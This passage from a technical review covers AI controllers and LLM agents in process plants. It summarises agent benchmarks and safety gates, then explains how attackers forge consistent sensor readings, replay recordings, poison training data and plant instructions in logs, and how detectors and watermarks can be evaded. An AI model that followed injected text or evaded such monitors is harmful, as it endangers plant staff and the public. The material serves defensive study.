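| Scheduled retraining | Each model overreacts to data that the previous one produced | Successive models change in opposite directions | Older data in the training set, and smaller changes at each deployment |
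| Continuous adaptation | Parameters drift while the plant is calm | Parameters change while the plant does not | Hard caps, and a pause when signals are weak |

For most slow process plants, a frozen model with occasional retraining is the safer default. Engineers can test each version before it reaches the plant and return to the previous one if it performs badly. A continuously adapting controller keeps changing after it has been tested. Continuous adaptation makes more sense where the plant changes faster than engineers can retrain and test a model, and where normal operation produces data varied enough to learn from.

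Retraining on a fixed schedule is a poor choice, because a month of steady operation may provide almost no information about the valves' effects. It is better to retrain when prediction errors grow, and to include a period with test signals in the new data. Engineers should also compare the commands that the old and new models would issue in the same recorded states. In the batch example at *s* = 1.25, that comparison would have shown that the second model commanded heating where the first had commanded strong cooling.

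## Language-model agents as plant supervisors

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) use software tools and issue commands. An agent supervising a plant may act only a few times an hour. Even if the model's weights are frozen, it can behave unpredictably because every new alarm or trend changes the text it responds to.

### From alarm to command

If the pump that returns liquid to the top of a distillation column fails, OperAItor, the open-source framework by Vyas and Mercangöz, goes through several steps to produce a command. Only some of these steps need an LLM.

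The first step, monitoring, is purely statistical. A model fitted to 3,040 samples of normal operation tracks 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight basic controllers. It includes the outputs because a controller can mask a faulty sensor, but its own output shifts when it does. One statistic measures how far the plant is from its usual range, and a second measures how far the signals depart from their usual relationships. The software confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples, taken half a minute apart. In separate tests, it took two minutes to confirm the failed pump and one minute to confirm a fault in a pressure sensor that suddenly read low.

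Either an LLM or a set of fixed rules then ranks the possible faults. Across 20 fault scenarios, the rules ranked a true fault first in 14 and the LLM GPT-5 nano did so in 15. Both ranked a true fault in the top three in every scenario. The framework looks up the top-ranked faults in a knowledge graph, a database of 680 items and 1,157 relations. The graph links the failed pump to its standby and to the command that starts the standby. A planner summarises this material, and an LLM proposes up to three commands with a justification.

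Software checks that the LLM's commands exist and are within their permitted ranges. A second check may then assess whether they are sensible. If it rejects them, the LLM can try again up to three times. The agent can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, such as emergency cooling. It cannot move a valve directly, retune a controller or change a trip limit.

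### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu distinguish autonomy from agency. An autonomous system issues commands without outside help, while a system with agency can also change how it arrives at those commands. A PID controller with fixed settings is therefore autonomous but has no agency. They define five levels, each including the capabilities of those below it.

| Level | What the AI may change during operation | Example in a plant |
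|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A PID controller with fixed settings |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | An adaptive controller that adjusts its gain |
| 3 | Which of several existing controllers or tools is in use | A switch from PID to MPC during start-up |
| 4 | How the components are connected | A soft sensor inserted between instrument and controller |
| 5 | The objectives and the design itself | An energy target in place of a production target |

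OperAItor's agents choose from a fixed list of commands, as at Level 3, but they also choose setpoints, which can count as choosing objectives, as at Level 5. An agent's level alone is a poor guide to its risk, because an agent that can move one setpoint by 2 °C may be less dangerous than one that can switch freely between controllers.

The main result in the paper is a stability condition. It tracks the whole system's distance from its target with a Lyapunov function. Suppose this measure shrinks at a rate γ when the controller stays the same. Every kind of change during operation uses up part of that rate, and the loop is stable if

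$$\gamma > L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c}.$$

Here ρ is the speed of adaptation, η the speed at which the objectives change and τ̄ the longest total delay. The factors *L*_θ, *L*_d and β express how strongly each of these affects the measure. A switch between controllers can multiply the measure by up to ν_σ, and a change in how the components are connected by up to ν_c. The average times between such events are τ_σ and τ_c.

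Suppose γ is 0.1 per minute and each switch can double the measure. With no adaptation or delay, switches must be at least 7 minutes apart on average. If adaptation uses up 0.04 of the 0.1, the minimum rises to 12 minutes, and if delay uses up another 0.03, it rises to 23. An agent that thinks for longer must therefore switch less often.

Engineers can enforce a minimum time between controller switches with hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for switching in each direction. Suppose an agent switches to a stronger controller when a temperature is 3 °C too high, and switches back only when it is 3 °C too low. If the temperature changes by at most 0.5 °C a minute, the switches are at least 12 minutes apart.

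Eslami and Yu simulated a small system that switches between two controllers, each stable by itself. They estimated γ at 0.609 per second.

| Run | Minimum time between switches | Delay | Used by adaptation | Used by delay | Used by switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow changes | 4 s | 0.03 s | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.197 | Settled |
| Fast changes | 0.4 s | 0.20 s | 2.800 | 0.500 | 1.971 | Diverged |

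These two runs don't show that the combination of changes matters, because in the fast run either adaptation or switching alone would have broken the condition. A second experiment, which varied only the delay and the time between switches, is more informative. In it, longer delays required longer waits between switches.

The estimate of γ is also doubtful. It comes from one controller's equations without their delayed term. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slowest part of the response decays at only about 0.10 per second, so the slow run would fail the condition too, although it settled. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a stable loop can fail it. Eslami and Yu acknowledge this, and also that its constants may be hard to establish for an LLM. For now, the formula is more useful for showing that delay, adaptation and switching all reduce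 the same stability margin than for testing a real agent.

### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz tested their agents on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. Five of its pumps each have a standby, and six of its 11 safety functions stop the whole plant. The chemistry is hypothetical, because real plants run this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

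Ten scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a stuck heater or a leaking vessel, and ten combine two or three. The first fault always occurs at minute 10. Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop. All faults are temporary and end at scheduled times. In those 18 scenarios, they last until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent has to keep the plant running until they end.

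In the first of two protocols, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault persisted, and an LLM diagnosed the fault. In the second, the model made a decision only after a new event, such as an alarm or a failed pump, and fixed rules diagnosed the fault. The second protocol also included three open models that ran on a local computer: Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

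### Five ways to check a command

The simplest arrangement checks only that the command is within the permitted ranges. In the second, another call to the same LLM acts as a judge. It reads the proposal and the plant data and decides whether the command addresses the fault, moves the plant in the right direction and keeps it away from the protective limits. The judge does not calculate the command's effects, and it may miss errors in the proposal because the same model produced it.

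The third arrangement simulates each proposal for 30 minutes in a digital twin to find a command that restores normal operation. If it finds none, it can still apply the best proposal, as long as that is better than doing nothing, and then schedules another decision ten minutes later.

The last two arrangements use ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), a set of rule-based checks. The LLM must fill in a record for each command, and the record passes through a series of gates.

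| Gate | What the gate requires | Example of a rejected proposal |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | A complete and valid record | A request to bypass a safety function |
| T1 | Evidence that exists in a trusted log of plant data | Emergency cooling without the required evidence |
| T2 | The relevant hazard | A record that names no hazard |
| T3 | Authority, operating mode and procedure | A setpoint change that skips a required step |
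| T4 | An acceptable 30-minute simulation | A command that would push a pressure past its limit |

One arrangement uses T0 to T3, which need no simulation, and the other adds T4. T4 also rejects a command that would bring the plant much closer to a limit than doing nothing would. It gives each quantity a margin of 1 at its normal value and 0 at its limit, and rejects a command if the smallest margin would be more than 0.2 lower than without the command. The column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and its limit is 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.21 bar without action and at 1.30 bar with the command, the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.14, and T4 rejects the command even though the pressure would stay below its limit. T4 can also block a command that only postpones a stop, whereas the digital-twin check can accept one.

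In a separate test with 20 deliberately improper proposals, the gates blocked 12. The paper explains why they rejected those 12 but not what happened to the other eight.

### How often the plant stopped

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. Without agents it was 18.

| Model and protocol | No check | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
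| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions after events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions after events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Even unchecked agents prevented many stops. The checks helped in the repeated-decision protocol. In the event-based protocol, they helped with the smallest model but made almost no difference for the other three, with 20 or 21 stops in 60 runs under each arrangement.

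Repeated decisions gave an agent more chances to do harm. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drained the drum faster. The plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 without an agent. The digital-twin arrangement instead reduced the feed rate and the column's need for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended. In another scenario, with a partly blocked hydrogen vent, the unchecked agent kept changing the feed rate and a pressure setpoint until the drum ran low. The plant stopped at about minute 237, after the original fault had ended.

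The LLM judge did not make the agents safer overall. Across the five rows, the plant stopped 46 times in 100 runs with a judge and 43 times without any check. In the repeated-decision protocol, the judge approved some commands that preceded a stop and rejected others that could have helped. The judges were small models reviewing their own proposals, so a stronger or independent judge might still help.

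Llama 3.2 3B improved most with the rule-based checks, but probably not because they blocked bad commands. Without a check, it issued no command in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With ADMIT T0–T3, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. A check can only reject commands, so another part of the arrangement must have led to the new ones. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback on rejected proposals guided the model. The ADMIT arrangements also used an LLM to plan, which may have contributed.

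Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. In the repeated-decision protocol, for example, ADMIT T0–T3 had four fewer stops than no check. Even if it prevented four stops and caused none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The evidence for Llama is stronger, because six stops would all fall on one side by chance only one time in 32. The dollar savings that Vyas and Mercangöz report add little to the stop counts, because a fixed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for about 90% of the loss without agents.

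The comparison with no agents also favors the agents. Of the 18 scenarios that stopped without help, seven were difficult for nearly every arrangement. Eight of the other 11 include a failed pump with a working standby. A fixed rule that starts the standby whenever the main pump fails might prevent most of those eight stops in seconds, without an LLM, but the benchmark includes neither such a rule nor a human operator. The remaining three scenarios, in which a restricted vent, a biased pressure sensor or both slowly upset the reactor, would show an agent's advantage over simple automation more clearly.

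### Four scenarios that no single action could save

Four of the seven difficult scenarios involve a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. The fault cuts the condenser's effectiveness to a fifth of normal. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully brings cooling back to only about a third of the normal level at the same temperatures.

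Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a catalogue of permitted actions for these four scenarios, including standby pumps, lower feed rates, emergency cooling and new temperature setpoints. No single action kept the plant within its limits, but a combination might, and the agents could issue up to three commands at once. Two of the scenarios also involve a failed pump, and a third involves both a failed pump and a leak, so recovery would probably need more than one action.

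If no recovery is possible, the agent should call for help or shut the plant down in an orderly way. But the stop count includes both orderly shutdowns and those that the agent caused. A plant that used it to choose between agents could favour one that takes risks to recover over one that recognises when to stop.

### What the paused clock leaves out

In all these runs, the simulation paused while the agent made each decision. The table shows the average time per decision in seconds, including time spent on any rejected proposals.

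| Model and protocol | No check | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 21 | 29 | 167 | 42 | 143 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after events | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions after events | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions after events | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after events | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

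The fastest fault, failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column, stops the plant in 414 seconds (6.9 minutes) if nobody intervenes. If detection takes two minutes, as in the monitoring test, 294 seconds remain. Four of the average times in the table exceed that, those for Qwen3 and Mistral with the digital twin and with ADMIT T0–T4. An alarm on the pump might start the decision sooner. But even with instant detection, Mistral with the digital twin would on average issue its command only nine seconds before the stop, and the standby pump also needs time to restore the flow.

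Slower faults leave much more time. The drum leak stops the plant after about 36 minutes and the biased pressure sensor after more than three hours, so a decision that takes several minutes could still be useful. But the agent's information may be out of date by the time it acts. During a 405-second decision, the leak drains 11 kilomoles of liquid, about a third of the range between the drum's low and high trip limits. The level controller would partly offset this by withdrawing less product, so both the level and the valve positions would have changed by the time the command arrived. If the agent acts repeatedly, the time it takes to decide also adds to the loop's delay and can make the loop oscillate, as in the tank with old level readings.

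Some of this delay is avoidable. With GPT-5 nano and the digital twin in the event-based protocol, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster simulator would help more than a faster LLM. A single call to a local model took 22 to 115 seconds on the computer used, which better hardware could shorten. OperAItor can also run without pausing the plant's clock, but the reported results don't include such runs.

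The digital twin had another advantage over a real one because it used the same equations as the simulated plant and started from the plant's exact state, including any active faults. Its predictions therefore included a leak even if the agent had diagnosed a pump fault. A real twin would have to infer the fault from measurements, and its model would contain errors. The ADMIT T4 gate relied on the same perfect copy, but the results for T0 to T3 did not, which makes them more relevant to a real plant.

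### Have stronger models been tried?

OperAItor's main experiments used only small models: GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models from 2025, and three open models from 2023 to 2025. The results are weak evidence of what the largest models of 2026 could do. Cost isn't an obstacle, since all 100 runs of GPT-5 nano in the event-based protocol cost $1.58 in OpenAI fees.

The somewhat larger GPT-5 mini diagnosed faults better, ranking a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios. In a smaller experiment on six scenarios that had gone badly in the repeated-decision protocol, the researchers gave both GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini extra information, such as an operating manual and a description of how the plant responds. With the knowledge graph, between zero and four of 12 runs avoided a stop, depending on the information supplied, while none of eight did without it. Both models sometimes proposed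 sending more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was already running low. A better diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee a better command, although the step from nano to mini is small and the scenarios were chosen because they were hard.

Independent results are also scarce. Misra and colleagues proposed ADMIT in 2026, and both of OperAItor's authors wrote ADMIT Bench, a benchmark built around ADMIT, with three others. Also in 2026, Schall studied a related approach that checks an LLM's commands against the plant's piping diagrams and operating limits. A test of OperAItor's checks by another group, on a plant that OperAItor's authors didn't design, would be more convincing than another run on the same plant.

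### A drying kiln with a drifting sensor

The Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents on a simulated sawmill kiln for drying timber. According to the trade publication Elektroniktidningen, the agents monitored the kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. When a humidity sensor began to drift, none of the models identified the fault, and the timber was damaged without any alarm.

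The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether a stronger model would have succeeded. It also doesn't say what other measurements the agents had. If the humidity reading was the only evidence of conditions in the kiln, no model could have found the drift. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, similarly says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. RISE is working on descriptions of industrial data that would let an agent look up what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are plausible, since 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but alarming in a cooling system. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

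Such descriptions would help with an implausible reading, but a drifting reading can stay plausible for weeks. OperAItor might also miss a slow drift. Its faulty pressure sensor jumped by 1.2 bar, which immediately upset the usual relationships between signals. In the event-based protocol, the agent acts only after an alarm or an abnormal statistic, and a slow drift might trigger neither until the damage was done. The ADMIT gates wouldn't necessarily help, because T1 confirms that a cited reading is in the plant's log, not that it is correct. Comparing the kiln's humidity sensor with a portable instrument at regular intervals, and giving the agent both readings, would be more dependable.

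## Deliberate manipulation of measurements and commands

A broken sensor is often detectable because its readings stop matching those from the rest of the plant, but an attacker can choose false readings that still match. Suppose a tank's level reading sticks at 2 metres while the inflow stays at 1 cubic metre a minute and the outflow drops from 1 to 0.8. A mass balance exposes the fault, because the flow readings show that liquid is accumulating. If an attacker also changes the outflow reading to 1 cubic metre a minute, all three readings agree with one another and with the plant model while the real level rises 10 centimetres a minute. Installing three level transmitters doesn't help if their signals all pass through a computer the attacker controls.

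Changing only the commands does less harm. If an intruder holds the outlet valve 10 points wider open than the controller commanded, the genuine level reading falls and integral action compensates. The plant's unexpected response also shows up in the residuals between measured and expected values. Changing both commands and readings is the dangerous case, because the controller then receives no feedback from the plant. In the reactor prone to runaway, an uncorrected temperature error grows by about 10% a minute, so an error of 0.1 °C would pass the point of no return at 10 °C after about 46 minutes, while the display showed a steady temperature.

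### Thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors combine the residuals into one number and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. *DynaMark* (2025), a study of machine-tool controllers, uses a common choice,

$$g = r^\top Q^{-1} r,$$

where *r* is the list of residuals and *Q* their covariance. For a single reading with a normal scatter of σ, *g* is just (*r*/σ)². The table assumes that the residual of the tank's level has a normal scatter of 1 centimetre, that the software checks it once a minute, and that a forged reading shifts it by 3 centimetres.

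| Threshold for *g* | Residual that triggers the alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching one forged reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 cm | 66 a day | 84% |
| 9 | 3 cm | 4 a day | 50% |
| 16 | 4 cm | One in 11 days | 16% |
| 25 | 5 cm | One in 3 years | 2% |

Operators will soon ignore an alarm that sounds 66 times a day, so in practice the threshold has to be so high that some manipulation goes undetected.

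The probability that an alarm reflects a real attack also depends on how common attacks are. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) simulates a cart that balances a pole while an attacker adds a false offset to its wheel sensor. The detector has a false-alarm rate of just under 5%, and the controller assumes that the detector misses 30% of attacks. At each step, an attack has a 1% chance of starting, and an attack under way has a 99% chance of continuing. With these figures, one alarm raises the probability of an attack to only 12%. A second alarm in a row raises it to 68% and a third to 97%, provided the detector's errors are independent. If attacks started only once in a million minutes, or about two years, an attack would be more likely than not only after six alarms in a row.

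### Why slow changes get through

Most plant models correct themselves with each new reading, so their estimates follow a reading that is falsified slowly. Suppose the estimate of the tank's level moves halfway towards every new reading. A forged drift of 0.05 centimetres a minute then shifts the residual by only 0.1 centimetres. With the alarm set at 3 centimetres, the expected number of alarms rises from 3.9 to 4.1 a day, which nobody would notice, but after a day the reading is wrong by 72 centimetres.

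A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, the type used in the pole-balancing study, adds up small residuals that point the same way:

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + r_k - b)$$

The alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a limit. The allowance *b* lets the sum fall back to zero in normal operation, but it also hides any steady shift smaller than *b*. If an engineer tunes the detector for exactly this drift and accepts one false alarm a month, the detector takes about 15 hours on average to respond, and by then the controller has moved the true level by 44 centimetres. For a drift half as fast, a retuned detector needs about 41 hours, and the error reaches 62 centimetres. Slower falsification therefore causes a larger error before the detector responds, whatever the value of *b*.

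An independent measurement works much better because it shows the accumulated error rather than just the small amount added each minute. Suppose a second level gauge has its own wiring and display, and each gauge has random errors of 1 centimetre. An alarm set at a difference of 6 centimetres also gives about one false alarm a month. It responds to the first drift within about two hours and to the second within about four, when the error is still only about 6 centimetres. This works only if the attacker can't change the second reading, so its signal should not pass through the same controller or network.

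### Secret test signals

An attacker can produce believable readings by playing back old recordings. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that this takes no detailed knowledge of the plant or its control logic. The recorded values agree with one another because the real plant produced them.

To detect replayed readings, the control system can add small, secret random moves to its commands while a monitor checks whether the readings respond. Control engineers call these moves a physical watermark. In the steam-heated vessel from the earlier example, moving the valve opening by plus or minus 1% changes the temperature by 0.5 °C after one minute. Random disturbances of 1 °C hide a single response, so the monitor averages over many moves. For each move, it subtracts the temperature it would expect without the move from the reading, then multiplies the difference by the move.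 The average is about 0.5 for live readings and about 0 for replayed ones. If the monitor treats an average below 0.25 as a replay, a 100-minute test gives a false alarm 0.6% of the time and misses a replay 1.3% of the time.

Like any test signal, this one makes the temperature less steady. Moves of 2% shorten the test to 25 minutes at the same false-alarm rate, but they raise the temperature's standard deviation from 1.29 to 1.63 °C. The reactor with 46 minutes to spare would need the larger moves or an independent thermometer.

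Much of the research tries to reduce this loss of control performance. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019), Liu, Mo and colleagues present an algorithm that learns a plant's unknown parameters while the plant runs, and they prove that the signal converges to the best trade-off between control performance and detection. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) chooses the controller together with the signal's strength and the commands that carry it, instead of adding a signal to a finished controller. *DynaMark* uses a reinforcement-learning agent to vary the signal's strength during operation, with a reward that penalises departures from what the machine would do without the signal. Another approach adds the secret signal to the measurements and removes it before they reach the controller, which leaves control performance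 unchanged.

A watermark in the commands fails against an attacker who has a good plant model and can read the commands as they are sent, because the attacker can then forge readings that include the expected response to the watermark. Plant records can help an attacker build such a model. CISA and its partner agencies warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage, and many AI projects begin by collecting data this way.

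### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of replayed readings. The security company Symantec analyzed the code and found that an early version recorded the plant's normal operating values and replayed them during an attack, so that operators would not notice anything wrong. This version also blocked operators from changing the valves.

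That version attacked the system that protected the centrifuges. Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the plant used unreliable centrifuges and depended on this system to isolate failed machines and relieve excess gas pressure. The malware took over the system's controllers and cut the legitimate program off from its real inputs and outputs. A watermark might have exposed the replay, but only if a separate device checked for it, because the malware could have disabled a check running on the controller.

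The malware's code is good evidence of what the attackers intended but weaker evidence of what happened to the centrifuges. Symantec says it is unclear whether the early version succeeded, and that the attackers later switched to changing the centrifuges' speed. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that the problems international inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause.

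In April 2026, CISA warned that hackers linked to Iran had disrupted operations at US infrastructure sites by altering the data on operators' displays and tampering with controllers' project files, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. The warning first covered one manufacturer's controllers. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports that a July update added controllers from Siemens, Schneider Electric and others. CISA's advice included taking controllers off the public internet and, on the first manufacturer's devices, turning the physical mode switch to "run".

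### Triton

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton, or HatMan, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. CISA's official analysis, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), found that the malware changed the controllers' firmware in memory so that an attacker could run custom code on them. According to the analysis, the main danger was that an attacker could disable or alter a process's ability to fail safely.

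Safety systems do not directly control the process, so weakening one does not disrupt a healthy process, but it could be very damaging when combined with malware that does attack the process, according to the US industrial emergency response team, quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Triton's known result was a shutdown of the site, according to SecurityWeek. Triton shows that a safety system is not guaranteed to protect an AI-controlled process from deliberate attack, even if it is separate from the control system. An attacker could weaken the safety system weeks before manipulating the AI's inputs, and the operators might not find out until they needed it.

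### Learned controllers under attack

Attackers can target controllers that learn from data before those controllers run. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter the records engineers use to design a controller for a linear plant, but who knows neither the true plant nor the design method. The paper counts an attack as effective only if every controller that a reasonable method could derive from the altered records makes the real plant unstable, and it shows that such attacks exist. The mechanism resembles that of the false vessel models described earlier, which fitted the records but gave the steam valve the wrong effect. A short test on the real plant before closing the loop, using readings the attacker can't alter, would reveal the mismatch.

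*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who sits between an operating plant and its RL agent, sending the agent forged, reassuring readings while driving the plant towards failure. Its detector is named after the Bellman equation, under which the value of a situation should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The paper proves that the detector finds the attack with high probability and avoids false alarms, provided the agent has an "information advantage". It is hard to verify that a plant's agent has this advantage, because the defender rarely knows what the attacker has learned.

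In *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Vu and Doan (2026) try to maintain control during an attack rather than detect it. They prove that their controller brings the system close to its target within a fixed time from any starting point, even under persistent attacks and disturbances. The controller keeps learning from stored data after the system has settled too much to provide new information. They demonstrate it on a simulated two-link robot arm, and the remaining error may be too large for an industrial plant. If an attacker shifts a tank's only level reading by half a metre and all the other data are consistent with the false reading, no learning method can work out the true level.

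None of these studies tests an operating process plant. They show which attacks are possible and what assumptions a defence needs, but provide little evidence of how often a defence would work.

### Instructions hidden in text

Language-model agents add a different weakness because they receive both instructions and data as text. An attacker who can write to a log, maintenance ticket or manual may be able to plant an instruction that the agent follows. This is called indirect prompt injection.

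*LogJack* (2026) tests whether commands planted in error logs can manipulate agents that diagnose and repair cloud computing systems. Error logs often quote text that outsiders typed, so an attacker needs no access to the system itself. The study covers eight models from seven providers under three sets of instructions, with 160 trials per combination, or 3,840 in all. It separately counts cases where the agent ran the planted command word for word and cases where the text influenced the agent less directly.

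Even 160 trials can't rule out a low attack success rate. If a model resisted every attempt, the 95% confidence interval that *LogJack* uses would still allow a success rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an agent that encountered 100 planted instructions would have a 90% chance of following at least one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 160 trials are five repetitions of 32 cases and similar cases tend to give similar results.

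*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of models that read security logs, reports that commercial models now largely resist direct injection. But planted text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. For example, a false note that a technician recalibrated a level gauge this morning could lead an agent to trust a wrong reading, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

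There is even less evidence on industrial documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found no earlier research that directly examined how targeted injection affects them. It points out that companies mostly use language models to turn existing documents into new ones, so a falsified value can pass from a data sheet into later engineering work. The Texas City level transmitter shows that a wrong density on a data sheet can do serious harm even without an attacker.

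An agent's design can limit the damage from an injected instruction. In OperAItor, the agent framework tested on a simulated plant, such an instruction could at worst lead to a permitted command within its permitted range. The instruction could also mislead an LLM judge that reads the same log as the agent, but not a rule-based check or simulation that uses only numbers. Neither the check nor the simulation would help if the attacker had also forged the numbers.

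### The agencies' guidance

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 has four principles: understand AI's particular risks, decide whether the plant needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. It lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the threats. It recommends that owners log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, have specialists attack the system as a test, and include AI failures in their incident plans. It also advises operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events.

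Some of its measures act on the control loop, and others are ordinary network security.

| Measure | Where it acts | Effect on a forged level reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative sensors to check the AI's output | Loop | Exposes the forgery if the attacker can't change both readings |
| Safe operating bounds and anomaly detection | Loop | Catches large or sudden changes but may miss slow ones |
| Return to conventional or manual control | Loop | Helps only if the replacement doesn't rely on the forged reading |
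| Access control, encryption, network segmentation | Network | Makes the reading harder to reach and change |
| One-way transfer of data out of the plant | Network | Stops the AI's connection from becoming a way in |

One-way transfer suits an AI in advisory mode, but an AI that issues commands needs a path back into the plant, and that path needs its own protection. Falling back to a PID controller removes a manipulated AI model from the loop, but a PID controller that receives the same forged reading will bring the tank to the same wrong level. Plants that use AI in a closed loop therefore need at least one independent measurement of every quantity that could become dangerous.

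Langner complained in 2013 that the usual response to Stuxnet was air gaps, antivirus software and security patches, which he thought showed a failure to understand how the attack worked. The 2025 guidance is better because it calls for checks on the process as well as on the network. But it leaves the thresholds to owners and operators, who face the trade-offs described above.

The agencies do not appear to have revised the document. Its version history lists only the original of 3 December 2025, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cited that version in October 2026. They have added related documents, including joint guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. This guidance warns that agents may gain excessive privileges, behave unexpectedly and make it unclear who is accountable. It covers AI agents in general, not plant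 control in particular.

Two further documents apply "zero trust", the practice of verifying every user, device and message as if an intruder were already inside. The first, from April 2026, recommends device inventories, segmented networks and controlled remote access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*. The second is the National Security Agency's October guidance for defence-related plants. Both cover general network security. Their measures can confirm that a reading came from the right transmitter, but a transmitter with the wrong settings, or one that an attacker has already altered, would pass the same check.

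## Protection while the plant runs: limits, safety filters and shutdown systems

Network security and careful training reduce the chance that an AI controller sends a harmful command, but neither rules it out. Engineers therefore add protections that act while the plant runs.

| Protection | What it must know | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Command and rate limits | The permitted range and speed of each command | A permitted command that is wrong for the present situation |
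| Watchdog timer | How long the plant can go without a fresh command | Wrong commands that arrive on time |
| Fallback controller | How to hold the plant steady | An upset that is already beyond its control range |
| Simplex monitor | The states from which the fallback can still recover | Faults in the sensors, the fallback or the monitor itself |
| Safety filter | The plant's state and the effect of each command | Harm caused by a wrong measurement or model |
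| SIS | Whether a few critical quantities have crossed their limits | Hazards its designers did not foresee |

### Limits, watchdogs and fallback controllers

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres and an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute. If the control system limits the outflow to between 0.8 and 1.2 cubic metres a minute, a bad command can move the level by at most 10 centimetres a minute. A tank that is 2.5 metres high and filled to 2 metres then takes at least five minutes to overflow, compared with one minute if the AI could close the valve. The limit gains time but does not prevent the overflow, because the AI can still hold the outflow at 0.8. The limit also restricts a good controller. If the inflow surges to 1.5, the level rises 15 centimetres a minute even at the maximum permitted outflow.

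A watchdog timer triggers a preset action if the AI stops sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat. It detects a crashed program or a broken connection. It doesn't detect a program that keeps repeating an old command, unless the program sends each heartbeat only after completing a new calculation. *Physical AI* describes a stricter arrangement, in which an independent mechanism lets through only commands that are fresh and admissible.

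The watchdog's time limit depends on how fast the plant can reach danger. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the distance a robot needs to stop before a person reaches it as the highest closing speed times the total signal delay, plus a margin for braking. They use the longest computing time instead of the average because low-cost computers occasionally respond much later than usual. The level in the tank rises by at most 10 centimetres a minute. If the watchdog waits three minutes and the valve needs another minute to respond, the tank needs 40 centimetres of free height.

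When the watchdog triggers, another controller has to take over the plant. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) runs a PID controller in parallel with a learned one. The PID controller takes over if the learned controller stops responding or proposes a setpoint outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides it. None of these triggers depends on the state of the plant. A learned controller could therefore send permitted setpoints on time and still drive a reactor to a temperature from which the PID controller can't bring it back.

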